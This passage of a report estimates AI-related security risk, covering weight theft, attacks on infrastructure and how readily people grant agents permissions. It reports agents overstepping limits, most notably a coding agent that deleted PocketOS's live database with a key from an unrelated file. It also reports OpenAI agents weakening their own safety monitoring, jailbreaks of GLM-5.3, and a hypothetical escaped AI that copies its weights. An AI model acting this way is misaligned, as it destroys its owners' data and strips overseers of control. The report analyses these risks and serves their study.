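Most of the statistics above describe the period just before AI became good at this work. Mandiant did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and blamed the vast majority of successful intrusions on human and systemic failures. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from beginning to end on its own. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing.

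The defenders found many flaws. Anthropic's early count was more than 10,000 in critical software, and by October the programme had helped uncover more than 100,000, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch over 270 flaws in Firefox, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The Chinese company Zhipu reported that its own model, GLM-5.3, found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

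These discoveries imply that the older CVE figures counted only the flaws people had time to find, which were far fewer than existed. The discoveries should help defenders in the long run, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that everyone has patched. In the short run, each one adds to the backlog of fixes at organisations that already needed a median of 43 days for the most urgent ones.

A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on six recent Firefox releases in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 of computing each. The experiment covered only one browser, and the researchers knew what they were looking for, but it shows that a small budget can now pay for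 work that used to need a skilled specialist.

GLM-5.3 is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download its weights. Its developer, Zhipu, cannot withdraw it or see what people do with it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in the comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

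How long a restricted model keeps its advantage therefore matters a great deal. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* explains that GLM-5.3 scored as high on Epoch's index of cyber ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their results needn't match exactly.

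The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) drew a similar conclusion in June. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports their warning that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks. An estimate of how well a system would withstand attack may therefore need revising within a year, even if nobody has changed the system. The direction of the revision is unclear, because break-ins could become rarer if defenders patch the flaws that AI finds, but the 2025 statistics are too optimistic if defenders fall behind.

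### How well AI companies guard their models

AI companies are a special case because a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model outside the company's control, and so could a model that copied itself. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, is the best-known measure of these companies' defences. It identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels. A company reaches a level if it could probably stop the kind of attacker listed for that level.

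| Level | Attacker the company could probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
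| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that the highest level was out of reach at the time and would take years of work and help from national security agencies. The scale is useful because it specifies which attackers a company is secure against, but its attacker budgets are out of date. Each attack in the Firefox experiment cost about as much as RAND's budget for an amateur's entire operation, and few amateurs could have done the same work in 2024. Breaking into one browser is a much smaller task than stealing a guarded model, but a company that met Level 2 in 2024 might no longer meet it with the same defences.

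Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published security aims, but these are not outside ratings of what their defences can do. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its newest model, designed to resist most criminal groups. The company did not claim that the standard would stop sophisticated insiders or states that target it specifically. The standard is roughly equivalent to RAND's Level 3 for outsiders and lower for insiders. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels when recommending how closely to guard models with particular abilities.

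Events in 2026 give some indication of how often software security fails. Tom's Hardware reports that unauthorised users got access to Mythos through a route involving a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors and information from an earlier data breach. They could use the model, which is different from having its weights. Yildirim mentions that a so-called ethical hack of OpenAI exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and that a former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. There is no public report that anyone took a model's weights in any of these cases.

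### The Cathedral intrusion

The *Washington Post* reported the most detailed public case on 26 October 2026, based on a draft by Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up. Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. It said that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find paths into Anthropic's internal systems, through flaws in business software made by other companies.

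The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of some user accounts. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

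Both sides accept that the intrusion happened but disagree about what it means. Cathedral called it a "wake-up call for every company in America" because weaknesses in ordinary office software had let it into one of the country's most advanced companies. It said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to the statement quoted in Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

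Neither company is neutral, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to the government and to businesses, and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's invitation. 凤凰网科技 reports that he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. In his view, every company faces the danger of connecting outside applications to its systems, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

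The "12 hours" covers only the route that worked. If Anthropic's account is right, Cathedral attacked Anthropic's own software without success for several days, then got in quickly through a supplier. The success shows that a capable attacker could reach the company's office systems in October 2026. The failures are modest evidence that the more closely guarded systems were harder to enter, though Cathedral may have had neither the time nor the permission to continue towards the weights.

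### From "somewhere" to "this system"

The evidence makes it nearly certain that some system somewhere can be breached, but it doesn't settle whether a particular guarded system will be breached before anyone notices. People often infer the second claim from the first.

Serious breaches can be common across all organisations but rare at any one of them, largely because there are so many organisations. Suppose that each of 10,000 organisations has a 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is breached that year is more than 99.99%. Cases like SolarWinds show that the risks to real organisations are not independent. Shared software makes it more likely that many are breached together, which matters if a catastrophe would require control of many systems at once.

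The AI system's target determines which of the two claims an argument needs. An agent that needed only spare computing power could use any of many poorly protected machines, so the first claim is nearly enough. An agent that needed one company's model weights, or the controls of one regional power grid, would have to get into that particular system. Statistics about the average organisation are weak evidence about that system's security, because its owner may have spent far more than average on protecting it.

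Repeated attempts also help an attacker, up to a point. If each attempt on a guarded system had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, and when they do, later attempts add little. Each attempt also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

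The words "before anyone notices" add a condition, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims detected the intrusion themselves 52% of the time and learned of it from an outsider 34% of the time. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before being detected, up from 11 the year before. In cases of espionage and of North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. These figures leave out intruders whom nobody has found yet, so the true times are probably longer. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered during tests had not detected the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

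Defenders can also detect an intrusion too late to prevent the harm. Anthropic cut off Cathedral on the day its monitoring flagged the activity, but that was too late to keep the salary details private. The same response would be quick enough against someone who needed weeks to copy a very large file without drawing attention. Anyone using a detection figure therefore has to estimate first how long the harmful action would take. If it would take an hour, a median detection time of 14 days gives defenders very little chance of stopping it, and even same-day detection might be too late.

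Suppose an estimator gives an attacker a 10% chance of getting into a particular guarded system within a year, and a 40% chance of then finishing the harmful action before anyone intervenes. The combined probability is 4%. Public statistics can't supply either input directly, mainly because they include so few failed attempts. Companies that pay outsiders to attack them could log every attempt, with the time spent, the system targeted and when the defenders noticed. Such a log would be more useful for estimating these probabilities than another year of breach percentages.

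## Estimating what a security failure could do to critical infrastructure

Breaking into a water company's email does not give an intruder control of its valves. To do physical harm, the intruder has to get from the office computers to the ones that run the equipment, get past devices that keep the equipment within safe limits, and finish before the staff take over by hand. An estimate that goes straight from "hackers can get into utilities" to "an AI could turn off the water" omits these steps.

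### From the office network to the equipment

*Operational technology* means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power switches. Many are simple controllers that do one job for decades, such as starting a pump when the level in a tank drops. Utilities usually keep them on a separate network from email and billing and restrict traffic between the two, so a stolen office password may not be enough to reach them.

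The separation between office networks and control systems is often incomplete, because managers want to see production figures at their desks and suppliers want to maintain equipment remotely. A small utility may also connect a controller directly to the internet because nobody is on site at night. An intruder who finds such a controller can bypass the office network.

Safety devices limit what the controllers can do. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a protective relay disconnects a power line that carries too much current, whatever the control room has ordered. Many modern safety devices, unlike a spring-loaded valve, contain a computer that an intruder could break into. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The safety controllers shut the plant down, and an investigation then uncovered the intrusion.

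Staff can also often run equipment by hand, if there are enough of them and they still know how. TechInformed's *Water cyberattacks span at least seven states disrupt operations* reports that in July 2026 the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised water utilities to practise manual operation.

### Three levels of effect

News reports use "hacked" for anything from a stolen password to a blackout. The cases are easier to compare on three levels:

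- **Access:** an intruder is inside an operator's network, but the service and the staff's control of it are unaffected.
- **Disruption:** the service stops, or the staff lose the ability to monitor or control equipment, and they recover within hours or days.
- **Lasting control:** the intruder can go on operating the equipment, or keep its owner from operating it, despite serious efforts to recover.

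Customers never notice some disruptions, so an estimator should record separately whether anyone lost power, water or heat. An intruder can also do lasting damage without keeping control for long. If an intruder destroyed a large power transformer in a minute, the owner might need years to replace it.

The closest public example of lasting control is Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Around 2009 and 2010, it destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges over several months at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, while the staff did not know why the machines were failing. Stuxnet shows that the third level is possible at a single site with the resources of two states, though Natanz did not provide a service that millions of people depended on every day.

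### Access that lasted for years

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI announced that the group had broken into organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The median in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days.

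The group's choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt operational technology in a crisis or war. China denies involvement. One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The hackers had been in its network for more than 300 days when the FBI told the utility about the intrusion in late 2023.

These intrusions belong on the first level. The agencies mostly described access to office networks, from which the hackers might later have reached the equipment, and they reported no blackout or water failure. But after this case, it is hard to treat a utility's clean record as evidence that no hackers are in its networks.

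### What attackers have managed to disrupt

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity in western Ukraine by disconnecting substations. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, reports that the attack affected nearly 225,000 consumers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* puts the figure at more than 230,000 residents and says the outage lasted up to six hours in some areas. The attackers, whom it describes as suspected Russian hackers, also flooded the power companies' phone lines so that customers could not report the outage.

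Staff restored power by hand at the substations. According to CCDCOE, the grid then ran under constraints because the attack had damaged the software in the control equipment. The six hours therefore measure how long customers were without electricity. The companies needed longer to regain normal control, and a second attack in that period would have hit a weaker system.

Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down its pipeline in May 2021 after criminals broke into its business systems. They got in with a password to an old account, locked up data and demanded a ransom. The company stopped the pipeline partly because it could not be sure that the intruders would not reach the controls. It paid about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline after five days, by which time drivers had emptied many petrol stations. An intruder can thus cause serious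 disruption without reaching operational technology, if the owner no longer trusts its own systems.

The best-documented recent attack took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares it to arson because its only purpose was destruction. The attackers damaged equipment at the grid connection points of more than 30 wind and solar farms. The grid operator lost remote control of the sites, but they kept producing electricity.

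The same attackers had spent a long time inside the systems of a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They had obtained accounts with wide privileges and could move freely. When they tried to run a program to destroy the plant's data, security software blocked it.

The public learned only in August that the attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the attack stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The operators reacted quickly, and customers did not lose heat. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. One cause was a faulty network configuration that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland and believes is widespread abroad, so other plants may have the same weakness.

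American water utilities suffered a series of less severe attacks in 2026. In April, the EPA (2026) and other agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers had disrupted equipment at some drinking-water and wastewater systems. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* notes that the agencies reported operational disruption and financial loss but did not confirm the number of victims.

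The attacks were worse in July, when CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers had targeted, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*. More than 30 were in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks target water systems in multiple states* (2026). Some utilities shut down parts of their systems or switched to manual operation. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* mentions pressure loss, flooding and boil-water notices, though officials had no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* reports that the attack there cut off remote monitoring but not the water supply.

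The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so even if all 100 targets were separate utilities, they would be about 0.2% of the total. That figure isn't an upper limit on what attackers could do. The July alert warned that outside suppliers had set up similar networks for many customers, so an attacker who succeeded against one might be able to repeat the attack on others.

### Failures without an attacker

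Attacks have rarely tested how well people cope when one fault reaches many systems at once, but accidents provide evidence about it.

A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines on 19 July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. By 29 July about 99% of the affected software was running again. Software of the same general type stopped the attack on the large Polish plant. Such software can protect thousands of organisations, but it can also be a *common cause*, a single condition that makes many systems fail together.

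The US air traffic system failed on 13 November 2026 for a more mundane reason, a bad router installation. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the explanation that Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave Congress. Technicians had failed to install the router at a remote site in Arkansas on 21 October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through despite trouble from a flaw in a fibre-optic line. A flood of messages then overwhelmed the network, and radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

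The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. It counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, not all of them due to the stop, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (2026) gives a total of nearly 20,000, which may include later days.

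L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. Any one upgrade is therefore very unlikely to cause a national failure, but the small risks add up over thousands of upgrades. The fault affected backup lines as well as primary ones, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing both.

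The January 2023 ground stop also had an ordinary cause. Contract staff accidentally deleted files while trying to fix a database (Schaper, 2023), and the FAA found no sign of an attack.

### The other outages of November 2026

The flight stop was one of several failures within a week, which led many people to suspect a coordinated attack. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for payment delays on 16 November. Apple's services failed the next day after an internal update. An NSA network for classified information also went offline. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected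 or that an attacker caused them. In a separate incident, hackers gained access to an unclassified CIA system.

Several officials and security experts suspected that hurried patching of flaws found by AI had caused recent tech outages. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, said that emergency patches change components that everything else depends on, and that companies often install them within hours without full testing.

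The mechanism is plausible, but it explains less of that week's disruption than the headline suggests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems had failed to restart after patching that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, and Bedford's later account of the flight stop involves a router upgrade, not a security patch. It is unclear from the public explanations whether AI-found flaws played any part in the other outages.

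Utilities still face a trade-off, because installing every fix at once will break some things, while testing each one for weeks gives attackers longer to use the flaw. An estimate therefore shouldn't count faster patching as a pure gain in safety. The Straits Times quotes a count of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363. An operator could install the fixes for those 1,363 quickly and test most of the others first.

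### AI systems in the control room

In all the cases so far, people gave the orders to the equipment or set up the systems that did. AI could change that, and has begun to in a few places. The most familiar uses are only advisory, such as predicting when a pump will wear out or flagging an odd sensor reading, but some AI systems issue commands. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling of several of its data centres, within set limits and with operators able to take over. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that AI had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention.

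Both were narrow programs built for one process, unlike an agent that can write code and send requests. They show that some owners will let software act on physical equipment without approval for each step. An estimator would need to know how many utilities do this and how many have connected general-purpose agents to their controls, but there is no good public count of either.

NSA (2025) announced joint guidance by American, Australian and other agencies on 3 December 2025. CISA and Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* accepts that AI can make infrastructure more efficient, but warns in particular that an AI model of a plant can drift, becoming less accurate over time, and that an AI system can bypass safety processes. It also says that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions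 in these settings.

Its closing section is about oversight. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* lists the main recommendations as keeping a person in the decision loop, building in mechanisms that fail safely, and watching for abnormal behaviour. These measures are sensible, but they are only recommendations, and a person in the loop can still make the wrong decision, as happened in Arkansas when the technician in charge of the router forced the installation through.

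The July 2026 advice to practise manual operation may matter more in an emergency. A utility that uses AI to run with fewer experienced operators could become more reliable in ordinary service but less able to recover from a failure. The attacks in Ukraine and Poland did limited harm largely because operators knew what to do.

### How reassuring is the record?

The table shows the highest level that each case reached.

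| Case | Highest level | Duration or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Close to lasting control, at one site | Months |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Disruption | Power back within about six hours |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Disruption | Safety controllers shut the plant down |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Disruption, by the owner's decision | Restart after five days |
| Volt Typhoon, announced 2023–24 | Access | At least five years in some networks |
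| Poland, 2025: large heating plant | Access | Security software blocked the destructive program |
| Poland, 2025: smaller plant and energy farms | Disruption | Short outage at the plant; customers kept heat and power |
| US water systems, 2026 | Disruption at some utilities | Temporary manual operation |
| US flight stop, 2023 | Disruption | About 90 minutes |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Disruption | Nearly all machines back within ten days |
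| US flight stop, November 2026 | Disruption | More than four hours, plus the backlog |
| Microsoft, JPMorgan, Apple and NSA, November 2026 | Disruption | Temporary |

A sceptic can fairly say that attackers often gain access and can cause serious disruption, but that people have always restored public services within days. Equipment has physical limits, staff improvise, and an attacker who cuts the power also alerts people that something is wrong.

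Security specialists often reply that past attackers held back. Volt Typhoon supports this view, since a group saving its access for a war has no reason to use it earlier, and we can infer little from its inaction about what it could do. Criminals also have a reason to leave victims able to recover, because they want a ransom. But the Polish attackers tried to cause irreversible damage in midwinter, after long preparation, and still failed to cut off anyone's heat. That is meaningful evidence that the defences work, although it comes from a single campaign, and at the large plant the result depended on one piece of security software.

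They can also argue that hardly anyone has tested simultaneous failures. The closest recent test was an accident on 28 April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. Investigators traced the failure to voltage problems. Operators restored both national grids by early the next morning, partly with power from France and Morocco. The recovery was fast for such a large failure, but the neighbours' grids were working and nobody was trying to undo the repairs.

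An AI system that had escaped oversight might keep adapting its attack while engineers tried to restore service. It could also act in many places at once, which is difficult for human attackers because each target needs skilled people. In 2018 the US defence research agency DARPA had engineers practise restarting a small grid on Plum Island, New York, while a mock attacker interfered. Few exercises of this kind are public, and none has combined a loss of power, communications and fuel across a whole country. The evidence on recovery therefore applies best to a single attack by people and only weakly to a coordinated attack by adaptive software.

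### The probability that each level supports

An estimator can put the chance that someone breaks into at least one utility somewhere in a given year at more than 99%. For a patient, well-funded attacker targeting one particular utility, a range of perhaps 10% to 50% over several years is defensible. The range is wide because nobody publishes the number of failed attempts and some intruders stay hidden for years.

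Disruption of at least one utility somewhere is also close to certain each year, as the water attacks illustrate. More specific events are less likely. Cyberattacks caused at least three blackouts in Ukraine from 2015 through 2025, in 2015, 2016 and 2022. At a constant rate, a country in Ukraine's position would have about a 24% chance of at least one such blackout in any year. That rate would be far too high for most countries at peace, because Ukraine was under sustained attack from Russia. Two accidental technical failures have stopped flights across the United States since September 2001, which implies a chance of about 8% a year.

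The argument about AI depends on how likely disruption is once a determined attacker has reached the relevant systems. In Poland, the attackers disrupted operations at the energy farms and the smaller plant but not at the larger plant, and no customers lost service. On that evidence, a reasonable estimate is around 50% for some loss of control and clearly lower for loss of service. Three targets in one campaign are too few to support a more precise estimate.

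No attack is publicly known to have gained lasting control of a service that millions depend on, but a small number of failed attempts can't by itself show whether the danger is remote or fairly large. If ten serious attempts to disrupt public infrastructure each had a 10% chance of leading to lasting control, independently of the others, all ten would still fail to do so about 35% of the time. Even with a 25% chance each, all ten would fail about 6% of the time.

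Physical limits, manual operation and the speed of past recoveries are reasons to put the probability well below 10% for human attackers of the kind seen so far. Given that a disruption has already occurred, a reasonable starting estimate would be about 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. This estimate rests on engineering judgement because no frequency in the record directly supports it. The upper end should be higher for a capable AI system that attacks many operators at once and resists their repairs. Anyone who keeps the 1% estimate for such a system has to explain why recovery would work as well as it did in Ukraine and Poland.

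## Estimating how readily people grant dangerous permissions

Hackers had to break into the Ukrainian and Polish power companies, but an AI agent's owner has a reason to let it in, since each extra permission lets it do more useful work. An estimator therefore has to judge how often people will give an agent the authority that a harmful action needs, whether or not they notice they are doing so.

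### Six ways to give permission

The online shop whose programmer asked an agent to repair the checkout page could give the agent authority in at least six ways. The simplest is a deliberate grant, in which the owner decides that the agent may publish changes to the live website. Under a broad default, the agent gets whatever the product's standard settings allow, without anyone deciding. In approval by habit, the agent asks before each command, but the programmer has clicked "yes" so often that they no longer read the question.

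An agent running under the programmer's account may also be able to use all the passwords and keys that earlier jobs left on the programmer's computer. Or the shop may fail to remove access after the job ends, often because nobody has been assigned to do it.

In the sixth case, the agent takes an instruction to permit more than its author meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's agents took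 routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Most published numbers measure approval by habit and provide little evidence about the other five. A company whose staff read every request carefully could still give an agent far too much authority through any of those.

### What users of coding agents approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and an earlier Anthropic post gave 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and neither figure proves that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention.

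The approval rate for dangerous requests is the more useful figure. To measure it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue probably explains much of the drop, though people who click through requests quickly may also reach their fiftieth sooner.

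Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a second AI model checks each action in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode had let through, so using both checks would have blocked 943.

These results come from a company that was about to make auto mode its standard setting, so it had an interest in showing that the old method worked badly. The testers also had little to lose, and a developer whose own customer database is at stake might read more carefully. Even so, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people can't safely approve actions every few steps, but he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions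 in material that the agent reads.

Auto mode did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Using an AI model instead of a human approver reduces approval by habit, but the model can misread an instruction just as the agent did.

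Many users had already stopped answering permission requests. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the requests. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while large organisations kept the choice for now. The 97% figure will describe fewer and fewer sessions, because a default now grants authority that users once gave request by request.

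Experience also changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Some seem to have replaced checking in advance with watching and stepping in. That can work well when a long repair gradually goes wrong, but it can't prevent a harmful action that takes a few seconds.

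### Phone permissions and browser warnings

Security researchers had studied the same habit on phones. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the list of permissions during installation. Only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

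People who approve a request may object once they understand it. In a 2015 study by Primal Wijesekera and colleagues, 36 people carried phones that recorded how apps used their permissions. When the researchers later asked them about particular requests, at least 80% of the participants said they would have blocked at least one, and overall they would have blocked over a third of the requests.

People heed browser warnings more often. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in 2013. Users ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They ignored about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates but 33% of Firefox's. A warning's design and how often it is a false alarm apparently both make a large difference.

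The 86% approval rate among Anthropic's testers is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to rare and obviously serious requests. An engineer deciding whether to let an agent operate a city's power switches might face that question once in a career, and would probably discuss it with several colleagues first. The rate is more relevant if the agent gets that permission and then asks the engineer to approve a hundred switching operations a day.

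### From an approval rate to a number of approvals

The risk depends on both how many dangerous requests people receive and how often they approve them. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that a developer answers 50 requests a day for 250 working days. The developer would see 12 or 13 dangerous requests that year and, at the testers' rate, approve about 11 of them. An automatic check that misses 11% of dangerous requests would let through one or two.

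A company with 1,000 such developers would still let through almost 1,400 dangerous commands a year with the automatic check. At that scale, some agent is practically certain to get permission to do something dangerous, and better checks mainly change how often this happens. But a dangerous command in a coding project usually threatens only one company's data, so these numbers don't show how readily people would grant the authority that a catastrophe would require.

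Nobody has published a good figure for the one in 1,000. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these sessions had already looked suspicious, so the rate across all sessions must be lower. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

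### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database in about nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, using a key it had found in an unrelated file.

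Crane had created that key himself, to add and remove web domains. He says Railway never warned him that the key could also delete data, and that he would not have stored it if he had known. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the key had access to everything in the account. He says Railway also offered keys limited to one workspace or one project, but admits that the key-creation process did not make the choice obvious.

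Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be limited at all. Railway is the better authority on what it offered, but Crane was partly right. The narrower keys on Abdelwahab's list only work in a particular place, such as a single project, and he mentions none that can only manage domains. A key for PocketOS's live project might therefore still have been able to delete the live database.

By Crane's account, nobody meant the agent to have production-level access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the agent "was allowed to operate with" that access, which makes the grant sound deliberate.

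Reports also differ about the backups. Crane first wrote that they had disappeared with the database, and he restored the service from a three-month-old copy. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also describes the loss of all backups and significant data loss. But according to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster copies at another site. Railway then recovered the database, which Crane confirmed in a message of 27 April quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The lasting damage was much smaller than first reported, although on the Saturday rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

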